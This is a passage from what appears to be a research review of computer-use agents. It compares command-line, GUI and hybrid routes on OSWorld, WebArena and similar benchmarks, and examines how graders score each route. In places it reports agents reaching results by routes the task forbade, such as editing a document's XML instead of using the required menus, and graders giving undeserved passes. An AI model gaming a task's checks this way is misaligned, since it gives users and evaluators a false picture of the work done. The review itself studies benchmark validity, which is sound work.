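Most of the gaps for single applications amount to a few tasks. The GIMP percentages fit 15 and 11 passes out of 26, and the Writer percentages fit 18 and 20 out of 23. The Thunderbird figures appear to be 11 passes out of 15 and 11 out of 14. If so, the two agents passed the same number of tasks, and the vision agent's total leaves one out. This table is therefore not good evidence that email suits vision or that media players suit code.

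The overall difference is also too small to show that the command line is better. It amounts to six or seven tasks, and its standard error is about three points if we treat the two runs as independent. Li and colleagues describe the two as on par. They also report that the grader could miss a refusal that appeared only on the screen, which may have lowered the vision agent's score on the 30 or so infeasible tasks. A few such misses could account for much of the gap.

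The saving in turns is much clearer, though the two agents' turns are not quite comparable, because a single command can contain a whole script while the vision agent usually has to look at the screen again after it clicks. The contrast between turns saved and tasks gained is sharpest in Calc, where the command-line agent needed about a third as many turns but passed only 2.1% more of the tasks, even though Epoch AI had singled out spreadsheets as especially suitable for scripts. In Chrome, the saving was only four turns, probably because an agent that controls a website through code still has to work through its pages one after another.

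Some of the saving also comes from the vision agent's inefficiency. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Abhyankar and colleagues of the minimum number of clicks, text entries and keyboard commands each task requires. The median is six, and only about 12% of tasks need more than 20, so an agent that averages 29 turns takes many more steps than most tasks need.

### Why the trial found more than the review

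The gap between the 79.1% and Epoch AI's estimate is even larger than it first appears. The command-line agent never saw a window, so the fairest comparison is with the 15% of tasks that need only a terminal. Even if the agent passed every task in both of Epoch AI's groups, the tasks it passed outside those groups would still make up about a third of the benchmark.

One reason is that an agent can often get information from the system that a person would get from the screen. In the task with the blank cells, the reviewers assumed the model would interact with the desktop to find out which spreadsheet was open. A command-line agent can instead look for recently changed spreadsheets, or list the running programs and see which file LibreOffice was started with. If either works, the agent doesn't need the GUI even for the small part of the task that seemed to require it.

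Whether an agent needs the GUI also depends on what it already knows. *CUA-Universe* (2026) describes an OSWorld task in which the user wants VS Code to stop moving the cursor back to the editor during debugging. An agent with both GUI and command-line access used 12 GUI actions to find the relevant setting, then made five command-line calls to write it into the settings file and check that it had stayed there. A GUI-only agent used up its limit of 60 actions searching and clicking in the settings window and failed. An agent that remembered the setting's name could have skipped the 12 GUI actions, but a reviewer who reads only the task can't tell which agents will remember it.

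The two studies also define GUI use differently. Epoch AI asked whether a terminal and scripts could replace the intended clicks, while Li and colleagues asked only whether an agent could succeed without seeing pixels. A script that fills in a web form through an automation interface still uses the site's page, even though the agent never looks at it. Some of the Chrome tasks that the command-line agent passed may therefore count as done without vision but not without the GUI.

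A stricter definition would probably give a lower figure. In *GUI vs. CLI*, the command-line agents could inspect files but could change them only through ready-made skills or the application's own commands. Under that rule, a Python script that rewrites a spreadsheet file would not count. The agent in the OSWorld re-run had no such restriction, so its score includes whatever it achieved by editing files directly. The score therefore reflects how far general coding ability can go on these tasks rather than how good the applications' own commands are.

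Grading may also have contributed. Li and colleagues replaced OSWorld's own graders with a GPT-5.5 judge that inspects the virtual machine and passes an agent that achieved what the user wanted by any path. They reviewed the judge's reasoning by hand and used it for both agents, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them. But the 79.1% is not directly comparable to leaderboard results. Codex and Claude Code have scored lower when run from the command line.

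### What each method can establish

Reading the tasks shows what the benchmark asks for better than test runs do. Unlike a test run, it can identify the tasks where the user requests a terminal and separate them from those where a script substitutes for the intended route. A ban on code would target these substitute scripts.

Reading the tasks is a less reliable way to predict what agents will manage, and it can err in either direction. In *OpenComputer*, the command-line agent passed fewer tasks than the GUI agents, even though the researchers had judged all of those tasks suitable for a terminal. A task may be possible without the GUI but harder to do that way.

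A trial gives firmer evidence of what is possible, because every genuine pass shows that the task can be done without the screen. A failure is much weaker evidence that the screen is needed. The command-line agent failed about 75 tasks, but the vision agent failed about 80. Some of the 75 may be faulty, since Epoch AI found serious errors in roughly 10% of the benchmark, and others may have been too hard for this model. The share of OSWorld that requires seeing the screen is therefore probably below 21%, unless the judge passed many attempts it should have failed.

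Research on phones shows how far a trial can underestimate the share of tasks that can be done without the GUI. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in Android apps. The agents could not see the screen and controlled the phone through the Android Debug Bridge, a tool for sending it commands from a computer. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, passed 71.8% of the tasks.

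Gu and colleagues then used a language model to help them write a command-line solution for every task. They allowed up to five attempts per task, using the grader's feedback to improve them. A solution had to pass the grader without taking the answer from the grader's code, and three outside professionals reviewed each one. They succeeded on 103 tasks, or 88.8%. The best agent's score was 17 points lower, so it underestimates the share of tasks that can be done without the GUI.

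The other 13 tasks involve work such as copying figures from a photographed receipt, drawing freehand, or recording audio. The agents' scores support this division. Claude Code passed 71.8% of all tasks and 80.9% of the 103. Both percentages work out to about 83 passes, so it apparently passed none of the 13. A similar calculation suggests that GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, the strongest GUI agent that Gu and colleagues ran themselves, passed about half of them. Scores on these 13 tasks are the best measure of how well an agent uses a screen, but the tasks make up only 11% of the benchmark.

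The same exercise would be worth doing for OSWorld. Written solutions would show which tasks a script can complete, regardless of the model being tested, and would leave a smaller set that probably needs the GUI. The researchers would have to check the solutions against both OSWorld's graders and the user's request, since a result produced by code may satisfy one but not the other.

### What follows for an OSWorld score

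GPT-5.5 scored in the high seventies on OSWorld without ever seeing the desktop, so a score in that range does not by itself show that an agent can navigate one. This supports the complaint that OSWorld has poor construct validity as a test of GUI skill. A higher score isn't proof of GUI skill either, since a better coding agent might pass more tasks than GPT-5.5 did.

The same result also weakens the argument, often made by people who want benchmarks to accept any route, that an agent without code is handicapped. On OSWorld, GPT-5.5 lost almost no accuracy when it had to use screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, although it took twice as many turns. When Epoch AI wrote its review, agents with code tools scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard than GUI-only agents. Those agents differed in more than their tools, but the narrowing gap is consistent with the GitLab results, where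 APIs helped weak browsing agents most. For a model that is good at both, the choice of interface has less effect on the OSWorld score than on which skills the score measures.

The vision agent's 77.3% may include some scripted work, since it could presumably have opened a terminal window, as Claude Sonnet 4 must have done to install its packages. OSWorld's tasks are also mostly short and use open-source programs whose files are easy to reach. The parity is weak evidence about work that needs both interfaces, such as WeaveBench's own tasks.

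None of this shows that a particular agent used scripts. For example, we can't attribute 45% of a model's score to code and the rest to GUI skill, because the model may have done every spreadsheet task by clicking. Agents that work quite differently can also get similar scores. Qwen-UI-Agent, which can mix clicks with shell commands, scored 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified according to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), close to both of GPT-5.5's results under the other grader.

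Only the record of an agent's actions can show which route it took. Lu and colleagues searched these records for GPT-5.6 Sol on 105 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, looking for any command that moves the mouse or presses a key. Thirty runs contained none, and the other 75 mixed such commands with terminal work. The agent fully completed 33.3% of the tasks it did without these commands and 25.3% of the others. This doesn't show that avoiding the GUI helped, because the agent chose its own route and the tasks it could script from start to finish may have been easier.

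Even these records need interpretation. Lu and colleagues counted a run as mixed even if the agent simulated a keypress just to bring a window to the front, and as terminal-only if the agent controlled a browser entirely through code. A mixed run may therefore have involved almost no GUI work, while the agent in a terminal-only run may have visited every page a person would have.

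## What desktop agents gain from combining code and clicks

GPT-5.5 passed about as many OSWorld tasks with only a command line as it did with only a mouse and keyboard. It may have failed different tasks each time, so an agent with both could outperform an agent with only one. Several research groups have built such agents and compared the same model with and without code. Adding code raised scores by as much as 15 points, sometimes made no difference, and in one case lowered them by 20. The effect depends largely on how well the agent chooses when to use code.

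### Splitting the work between a programmer and a GUI operator

CoAct-1 (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which led OSWorld-Verified in the summer of 2025, is an early example. It divides the work among three agents. An orchestrator running OpenAI's o3 reads the request and a screenshot, breaks the job into subtasks, and gives each one to a programmer or a GUI operator. The orchestrator never operates the computer itself.

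The programmer, running the smaller o4-mini, writes Python or Bash scripts, reads their output and corrects them for up to 20 rounds. The GUI operator runs a model that OpenAI trained for computer use, and it can click and type for up to 25 steps. When either agent finishes a subtask, another model summarises its work. The orchestrator sees only this summary and a new screenshot. The agent starts its next subtask with an empty memory.

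CoAct-1 solved 59.9% of the tasks with a limit of 100 steps and 60.8% with 150. The researchers also ran it without the GUI operator and without the programmer.

| Kind of task | Code only | GUI only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (documents, spreadsheets, slides) | 40.9% | 43.5% | 64.8% |
| Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC | 16.2% | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| GIMP and VS Code | 53.1% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| Operating system | 62.5% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
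| Several applications | 29.6% | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| All | 35.7% | 50.7% | 60.8% |

More than half of the additional tasks solved by adding code were office tasks. Code alone and clicks alone each solved just over 40% of office tasks, and the two together solved nearly 65%, so they evidently made up for each other's failures. Code added little in GIMP and VS Code. On operating system tasks, the version without code did better by only one task out of 24.

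Planning contributed more than code did. The GUI operator's model scored 31.4% alone with a 100-step limit. Adding the orchestrator raised the score to about 51%, and adding the programmer raised it to about 61%. When o4-mini replaced o3 as the orchestrator, the full hybrid fell to 43.4%, below the roughly 51% scored without the programmer. An agent that can both code and click can therefore do worse than one that only clicks if its planner is weaker.

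Access to code accounts for only about one of the five steps that CoAct-1 saved per solved task compared with GTA-1, a GUI-only agent. CoAct-1 averaged 10.2 steps and GTA-1 averaged 15.2, but CoAct-1 averaged 11.2 even without its programmer agent.

### Writing functions for each application

*ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent ready-made API functions for each application alongside the usual clicks and keystrokes, rather than letting it write arbitrary code. A language model writes most of these functions. Someone supplies example tasks, and the model identifies the operations they need, writes the functions in Python, tests them and corrects those that fail.

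With GPT-4o, the functions raised the success rate on OSWorld from 11.2% to 26.2%. The rate rose from 6.2% to 27.9% on office tasks and from 14.3% to 41.6% on GIMP and VS Code tasks. GPT-4o could hardly do office work by clicking, so almost any working alternative would have helped. On tasks that involve several applications, the rate rose only from 7.5% to 10.8%.

Lai and colleagues then trained small open models to use both routes and called the result AutoGLM-OS. The models first learned to imitate successful runs by stronger models. They then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded actions more likely. Every correctly formatted action in a successful attempt earned 1, whether it was a click or a function call, and every other action earned 0.

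After several hundred training steps, the model had become too predictable to discover better methods. The researchers retrained it on a varied selection of its own earlier successes, which made it more exploratory, and then resumed reinforcement learning. The best version scored 48.0% on OSWorld-Verified. The researchers measured the 15-point gain from the functions with GPT-4o, so we can't assume the functions contribute as much to this score.

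### Why a shell can lower the score

Functions like these have to be written for each application, whereas a shell comes with the operating system. But a model that has learned to click may not be able to use a shell effectively. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HybridCUA*, gave four existing agents a shell, and the agents' OSWorld scores fell by between 2.5 and 11.5 points. One of them, EvoCUA-32B, used the shell in only 0.15% of its steps.

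The score of Qwen3.5-9B, the small open model that Chen and colleagues later trained, fell from 38.8% to 18.4% when it received a shell. The model also took fewer steps, but the researchers attribute this to early failures.

The trained agent HybridCUA-9B does everything through a single action that runs a shell command. The command can be an ordinary one, such as copying a file, a short pyautogui script that clicks and types, or a combination of the two. While formatting an essay, for example, the agent closed a menu with pyautogui and checked the saved file's fonts and line spacing in the same action.

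The model first learned from about 5,000 recorded runs, some using only the GUI, some only commands and some a mixture. For the reinforcement learning stage, the researchers prepared 3,000 tasks with automatic checkers. They had a model attempt each one 16 times by GUI, 16 times by command line and 16 times with both, then labelled the tasks on which commands had a clear advantage. The reward for an attempt was:

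R = R_acc + 0.1 × R_CLI

R_acc is the reward for completing the task. R_CLI is 1 if the agent succeeds and its choice matches the label, meaning it uses at least one command on tasks where the label favours commands and none on the others. Otherwise it is 0. A separate penalty applies to any command that fails in the shell. When the researchers removed R_CLI, the agent was about as accurate but saved fewer steps. Without the penalty, 16.5% of commands failed, compared with 11.5% in the full version.

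HybridCUA-9B solved 53.6% of OSWorld tasks in an average of 14.0 steps. A GUI-only version of the same model solved 50.4% in 22.1 steps. This is the best-controlled comparison of the group, because the researchers trained the GUI-only version separately, with a comparable set of recordings and the same reinforcement learning tasks. The 3.2-point difference is only about 12 tasks, but the hybrid version took over a third fewer steps.

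The way the researchers presented the two routes mattered more than that. In one test, they trained the model on the same recordings but gave it separate tools for the GUI and the shell. After the first stage of training, it scored 38.8%, compared with 46.0% for the version with the combined action and 44.2% for the GUI-only version. Adding the shell therefore improved the score slightly when it shared an action with the GUI, but lowered it when the two were separate tools.

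The finished agent's mix of commands and GUI actions depended on the task. Commands made up 84% of its steps on operating system tasks but only 26% in Chrome. It used commands for nearly all of its checking, and used the GUI more often when it had to position something on a page.

### Keeping the agent from drifting toward code

*OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, to choose between GUI actions and running Python or Bash. The model first learned from about 31,000 samples of successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, mixed with general training data. During reinforcement learning, the only reward for a valid attempt was the task's score, with no bonus for choosing a particular route.

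Under the standard training algorithm, GSPO, the share of the model's actions that ran code still rose from 27.9% to 40.0%, while its success rate fell from 62.8% to 60.5%.

Yang and colleagues blame the way GSPO weighs long actions. For each token (a short piece of text) the model writes, the algorithm divides the probability the updated model gives it by the probability the earlier model gave it. It then averages the logarithms of these ratios over all the tokens in a training sample. A script contains many more tokens than a click, so it has much more influence on the average.

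Their version first averages the log ratios within each action and then averages across the K actions in the sample:

w = exp[(1/K) × Σ (average log ratio for action k)]

Suppose a sample contains three clicks of 20 tokens each and one script of 300 tokens. The script has 83% of the weight in the standard average, which counts each token equally, but 25% in the new one, which counts each action equally. After training with this change, the model used code for 26.1% of its actions, and its success rate rose to 66.4%.

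To measure what code contributed, the researchers switched it off in the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and the score fell from 62.8% to 52.1%. This 10.6-point difference is three times as large as HybridCUA's, but the two tests measure different things. Switching off code removes something the model had learned to rely on. A model trained from the start to use only the GUI might have scored higher than 52.1%, so the difference probably overstates what code adds.

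Another test suggests that a model doesn't need many examples of code to benefit from it. Yang and colleagues trained one copy on 10,000 GUI-only samples and another on 10,000 mixed samples, then let both run code. The GUI-only copy used code less often but still did reasonably well, scoring 57.6% against the other's 60.6%, so the collapse of the untrained Qwen3.5-9B is probably not typical.

### Does the gain shrink as GUI skill improves?

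The table lists the comparisons in which the same model worked with and without code or API functions, ordered from the lowest GUI-only score to the highest. CoAct-1 and OS-Helix used OSWorld-Verified, and the other two papers call the benchmark OSWorld.

| System and model | GUI only | Hybrid | Change (points) | Steps, GUI only | Steps, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComputerRL's functions, GPT-4o | 11.2% | 26.2% | +15.0 | not given | not given |
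| HybridCUA, Qwen3.5-9B before training | 38.8% | 18.4% | −20.4 | 31.6 | 22.1 |
| OS-Helix, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B before training | 39.2% | 42.8% | +3.6 | not given | not given |
| HybridCUA, Qwen3.5-9B after imitation | 44.2% | 46.0% | +1.8 | 26.3 | 19.8 |
| OS-Helix, Qwen3.5-27B before training | 46.6% | 46.5% | −0.1 | not given | not given |
| HybridCUA, Qwen3.5-9B after reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 53.6% | +3.2 | 22.1 | 14.0 |
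| CoAct-1, o3 with OpenAI's computer-use model | 50.7% | 60.8% | +10.1 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| OS-Helix, Qwen3.5-27B after imitation | 52.1% | 62.8% | +10.6 | not given | not given |

(CoAct-1's step counts cover solved tasks only, so they are not comparable with HybridCUA's.)

These results don't show that the gain shrinks as GUI agents get stronger. The weakest GUI agent gained the most, but the two strongest still gained about ten points each. Training or an orchestrator seems to matter more than GUI skill in this range. Among the three untrained Qwen models, code helped one, made no difference to another and badly hurt the third. Every agent gained after training or with an orchestrator to choose between code and clicks.

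The smaller differences call for caution because *OS-Helix* reports the GUI-only score of the untrained Qwen3.5-27B as 46.6% in one place and 42.6% in another, and this 4-point gap is larger than HybridCUA's whole gain.

The more serious limitation is that no GUI-only score in the table is above 53%, while GPT-5.5 reached 77.3% using only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. GPT-5.5 therefore has fewer failures left for code to fix. On GitLab, API access helped weak browsing agents most. The same may be true on the desktop, but testing this would require giving GPT-5.5 both code and GUI access in the set-up where it has already used each one alone.

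*CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.2% on OSWorld-Verified for a newer hybrid, a 27-billion-parameter model with GUI and shell actions. That is well above OS-Helix's score, but we can't tell from the score alone how much the shell contributed.

### Scores and costs on OSWorld 2.0

Hybrid agents have also done well on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add two tools to coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, which already have a terminal. One takes screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. The other operates interface elements through the accessibility tree and can carry out several actions in one call and report what changed.

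The table compares this system, HCU, and *LongHorizon-Harness* with other results for the same models.

| Model | Agent | Fully completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Official result | 31.4% | 68.3% | $28.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | HCU | 35.2% | 72.1% | $22.67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | CUA Driver | 31.5% | 68.8% | $10.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | HCU | 32.4% | 72.4% | $10.03 |
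| Qwen 3.7-Plus | Official result | 2.8% | 21.5% | 28,900 output tokens |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | LongHorizon-Harness | 8.3% | 35.2% | 104,000 output tokens |

With Opus 5, HCU fully completed about four more of the 108 tasks than the official run and cost 20% less. The agent program changed along with the interface, so we can't credit the whole gain to the extra routes.

The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is better controlled, but it doesn't test the value of code, because CUA Driver, an open-source interface for desktop agents, also had a terminal, screenshots and the accessibility tree. HCU's higher partial score therefore reflects a better design for the same three routes. HCU also cut the average time per task from 48 minutes to 38, at almost exactly the same cost.

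Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed HCU's tools one at a time in tests with GPT-5.4 on the original OSWorld tasks. Without screenshots and the mouse, the agent scored 66.1%, compared with 65.6% for the full system, a difference within the variation between runs. Without the accessibility tool, it scored 62.8%. The accessibility tool operates the application's own buttons and menus, so the first result doesn't mean the agent could do without the GUI. The tests also don't show what code adds, because the agent kept its terminal in every version.

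LongHorizon-Harness focuses more on planning and checking. A manager chooses one subtask at a time and sends it to a GUI agent or a command-line agent. An auditor then inspects the computer without changing anything, and the manager records work as finished only after the auditor confirms it. With Qwen 3.7-Plus, this raised the number of fully completed tasks from three to nine but used 3.6 times as many output tokens. With Claude Opus 4.7, the number rose from seven to twelve on a subset of 34 tasks.

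Some of this improvement probably does not come from combining code and clicks, because the same program also raised Qwen 3.7-Plus from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose tasks use only the command line.

### What goes wrong when agents mix routes

An agent that can use both code and the GUI can choose the wrong one. *LongHorizon-Harness* describes a WeaveBench task that required the agent to correct a document's heading styles through LibreOffice. Claude Code, running Qwen 3.7-Plus, edited the document's XML directly. The headings looked right, but the run scored zero because the agent had not followed the required procedure. LongHorizon-Harness scored 0.89 by applying the styles through the menus, then using code to read the XML and confirm that all 15 headings were correct.

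An agent can also keep using a route that has stopped working. In another task, Claude Code noticed that a dialog in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, was not responding, but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps.

Models differ in how readily they switch routes after an error. In HCU, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 each tried a different route next after 25% to 37% of their errors with the desktop tools. Claude Opus 5.5 did so after one of its 55 errors. It still scored higher with HCU than with CUA Driver, so retrying the same route is not always a mistake.

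An agent can also lose a script's edits if an application has the file open. The application usually works on a copy in memory, so its window may still show the old version after the script changes the file on disk. If the agent then saves from the window, it can overwrite the script's changes. HybridCUA ran this risk in the essay task, where it edited the file with a Python package while the document was open in LibreOffice Writer. It later checked the file on disk, which could confirm the edit but not whether Writer had loaded it.

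A safer method is to change the open document through the application's own scripting interface. In one of HybridCUA's training runs, the agent used this method to change the backgrounds of two slides in LibreOffice Impress. It then saved the presentation and compared the open version with the saved file.

Direct edits can also produce a file that the application doesn't handle as expected. In a WeaveBench spreadsheet task, Claude Code repaired a formula by editing the XML, but the errors remained when the file was reopened. It also made the edit before taking all the required "before" screenshots. It scored 0.45, while LongHorizon-Harness, which took the screenshots first, scored 0.87.

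Switching routes can also leave an agent with an outdated view of the screen. Suppose the agent takes a screenshot, then uses the accessibility tree to press a button that opens a dialog. If it then clicks at a position from the old screenshot, it may hit the dialog instead of the intended control. Before each click based on a screenshot, HCU compares the current window arrangement with the one in the last screenshot. If they differ, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. It also checks that a control from the accessibility tree still exists before using it.

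In the GPT-5.4 tests, out-of-date information caused errors in 88 of 10,783 calls to HCU's desktop tools, or 0.8%. But HCU checks only windows and controls for changes. If a script changes a file while the application's window stays the same, HCU would still let the agent click "Save" and overwrite the change.

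## Whether graders score code and clicks alike

WebArena has no rule against APIs, but it grades navigation tasks by the browser's final address. An agent that works only through APIs therefore fails these tasks even if it finds everything the user wanted to see.

A gap between two scores can come from the grader as well as from the agents. On OSWorld-Verified, a command-line agent running GPT-5.5 scored 54.0% under the benchmark's own graders and 71.8% after researchers audited the results.

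### Tasks that end on a page

ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the guide to a corrected edition of the benchmark, gives the WebArena task "Open my todos page" as an example. An agent passes by going to GitLab's to-do page, which takes one click in the sidebar. An agent that fetched the same list through GitLab's API would fail.

The check seems right for this task, because the user asked to have a page open and an API reply doesn't open one. It is less clearly right for other navigation tasks. For example, a user who asks to check out their assigned merge requests would probably be satisfied with a reply that lists them.

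The experiment by Song and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on how many tasks this affects. They judged 50 of 100 randomly chosen tasks to be unsolvable with APIs alone. Those 50 presumably include the tasks that need a page, but they also include tasks for which the site has no suitable endpoint, such as deleting a review, so the share lost to the page check is probably well below half. The hybrid agent's results support this estimate. It had a browser and could satisfy page checks, yet it solved only one more GitLab task than the API-only agent. If the page check had made the API-only agent fail many GitLab tasks, the hybrid should have had a larger lead, unless it failed those tasks too or failed as many others that the API-only agent solved.

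The page check can also pass agents that haven't completed the task, which again favours browsing, since an API-only agent could never benefit from this mistake. ServiceNow describes an agent that is supposed to retrieve some data but only opens the page containing it. The original WebArena passed such an agent for reaching the right page.

Newer benchmarks also use these checks. *WebChoreArena* (2025) grades its long, tedious web tasks with WebArena's three methods, including comparing the final URL.

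### What WebArena Verified changed

*WebArena Verified* (El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) is the corrected edition of WebArena that Chow and colleagues used to compare browsing and API agents. El Hattami's team audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired faulty checks. For the one baseline agent they tested, they report about 11% fewer false negatives, which are cases where the grader marks correct work as failed.

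The agent now reports, as structured data, what kind of operation it performed, whether it succeeded, what data it found and anything that went wrong. The grader converts dates, currencies and similar values to a common form before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month.

The new checks treat the two routes alike when the task is to answer a question. One task is to report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The grader scores only the answer, so it doesn't matter whether the agent read the figures from a page or got them from an API.

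For tasks that change something on a site, the abstract of *WebArena Verified* says that the benchmark verifies "backend state", meaning what the server has stored. An API call can change that state just as a form can. But the released software uses network events, which are records of the requests a browser sends while the agent works. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, tasks that change something or open a page typically need this network check, while questions may not.

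According to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, the grader reads a log of the browser's requests, with the address, data and response code of each. It recognises page loads partly by two headers that browsers attach to such requests. A Python script that calls an API doesn't normally send these headers, and its requests don't pass through the browser that produces the log.

Chow and colleagues give the example of a new post on the forum. The grader may check that the browser submitted the form and the server replied with a redirect. An agent that creates the same post through an API fails because that exchange never took place. Logging the agent's API traffic wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the API request may differ from the form's in address, method and data.

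Even a browsing agent can fail because of its route, since the network check can require a request to come from a particular page. In one of ServiceNow's examples, the agent has to reach a product page from the search page. An agent that typed in the product's address would fail, even though it reached the same page. The example shows that the software can impose such a condition, but not how many tasks have one.

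ServiceNow chose this design for reasons unrelated to APIs. The old checks looked for particular elements on a page and broke when the layout changed. They also needed a running copy of the site, whereas anyone can regrade a saved log later. The drawback is that the grader checks how the agent requested a change, not the resulting page. Saving a copy of the site's database at the end of each run would also allow later grading, without favouring browsers, though it would take more storage.

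Chow and colleagues built their own grader, which kept WebArena's original checks for answers and for changes to a site, and they corrected the reference data where necessary. For tasks that end on a particular page, they visited each page by hand, found something that appears only there, and required the agent to report it.

| Task | WebArena | WebArena Verified, as released | Chow and colleagues |
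|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Text of the answer | Structured answer | Text of the answer |
| Change something | Content of the site | Usually the browser's request | Content of the site |
| Open a page | Final address in the browser | Usually the browser's request | Information found only on that page |

The last row changes the task slightly, from showing the user a page to reading it for them. That is a reasonable substitute when the user wants the information, but not when they want to keep working on the page themselves.

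The grader gave browsing agents an extra way to pass. They received credit if their browser traffic satisfied WebArena Verified's own check, even if they failed the new one. Baya, which writes a complete program in advance, had to pass the new check. This difference could only have reduced Baya's lead.

### Codex and Claude Code on OSWorld-Verified

*Towards Universal Digital Agents*, a blog post from May 2026, gives the clearest sign of a grading problem on the desktop. The researchers installed Codex and Claude Code in OSWorld's virtual machine, gave each agent the task text without adding anything designed for GUI control, and then audited the results. The table compares their scores with the GUI scores they quote and with the WeaveBench team's re-run of OSWorld.

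| Command-line agent | Grading | Command line | Same model by GUI | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | OSWorld-Verified | 54.0% | 78.7% | −24.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | After audit | 71.8% | 78.7% (not audited) | −6.9 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 as judge | 79.1% | 77.3% | +1.8 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | OSWorld-Verified | 49.9% | 78.0% | −28.1 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | After audit | 68.5% | 78.0% (not audited) | −9.5 |

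With GPT-5.5, the GUI score is nearly the same under the benchmark's graders and the WeaveBench team's judge, but the command-line score varies by 25 points. A reader could conclude from these rows that working without a GUI is a severe handicap, a moderate one or none at all.

The grader is probably the main reason Codex's raw score is so far below the 79.1%. The audit alone closes 17.8 points of the 25-point gap. The WeaveBench judge accepted any path that achieved what the user wanted, and an auditor who corrects wrongly failed work presumably applies a similar standard.

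The remaining seven points could have several causes. The OpenClaw agent had an automation interface for controlling the browser, while Codex received only the task and would have had to set up something similar. The agent programs also differed in other ways. The judge may also have been more lenient than the auditors, which would make 79.1% too high rather than 71.8% too low.

The audited scores are totals, so they don't show which kinds of verdict changed, but OSWorld's design suggests some likely ones. On the 30 or so infeasible tasks, a coding agent running on its own might explain in words that the task can't be done instead of using OSWorld's special action for this. If the researchers didn't translate such replies into that action, the agent could lose up to eight points for correct refusals.

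A grader might also score code and clicks differently when the agent edits an open file. OSWorld's grader sometimes saves open files before checking them, which could overwrite a script's correct edit with the application's old version. The agent may not deserve the point, because a user who returned to the window and pressed "Save" could lose the work in the same way. An auditor who looked only at the script's output might give the agent too much credit.

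The post includes a searchable viewer with 710 recorded runs from the two agents. Other researchers could use it to sort the failures by cause and find out how much of the 18-point correction came from details like the refusal action and how much came from graders that reject a valid method.

The GUI scores also need an audit before anyone draws strong conclusions from the remaining gap. Graders probably marked some successful GUI runs as failures too, and correcting those errors would widen the gap again.

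### How often a recorded failure is wrong

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* gives an idea of how many failing grades given to GUI agents are wrong. The paper reviews 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and sorts them into genuine failures, correct work that the grader had rejected, and broken tasks that no agent could have completed.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
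|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. The figures for single benchmarks are much less certain. WebArena's five errors in 23, for example, are compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 42%.

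The types of error affect the two routes differently. WebArena's five errors came from matching the text of answers. In one, the agent correctly listed the five posts in a forum's top ten that recommended a single book, and the grader still failed it. An API agent that gave the same answer would have failed too. Broken tasks also hurt both routes in many cases. For example, one OSWorld task asks for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery data.

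OSWorld's eight errors are more relevant to the dispute, because its graders had missed valid alternative solutions. Code often reaches a result in a way the designer didn't expect, so graders with this weakness will probably reject scripts more often than clicks.

The Codex and Claude Code results are consistent with that. If the audit only turned failures into passes, it reversed 39% of Codex's recorded failures and 37% of Claude Code's. In the review of GUI runs, 10 of 57 OSWorld runs recorded as failures (17.5%) had been wrongly marked, and sampling error alone could put the true rate as high as about 29%. But this gap could appear even if the grader scores all agents alike, because strong agents make fewer real mistakes, so wrong verdicts make up a larger share of their failures. The two teams may also have applied different standards. If the people who audited Codex also audited GPT-5.5's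 GUI run, that would settle the question.

Standards vary among graders. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, two language models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104, the share of verdicts that a rater considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one group of people. Both models also found fewer wrongly rejected solutions when they had no screenshots, with one finding 8 instead of 14 and the other 6 instead of 10. A command-line run may have no screenshots, so its auditors need the finished files.

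WorkArena has no reported grading errors, which suggests that checking stored results doesn't have to be fragile. Its graders read particular records and fields in ServiceNow's database, where correct work can take only a few forms. OSWorld's tasks are harder to grade because a document or an image can be correct in many more ways.

The study covered only failures, so it gives no rate for undeserved passes. According to the study, a check of the finished product can credit an agent that used different software from what the task required. That mistake tends to favour code. WeaveBench's results suggest that undeserved passes can be common, because its judge's pass rate for GPT-5.5 was 20 percentage points higher when the judge was given only the deliverables. A benchmark could therefore reject valid scripts on some tasks and accept invalid ones on others, and its overall score would not reveal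 either problem.

### Two audits for OSWorld 2.0

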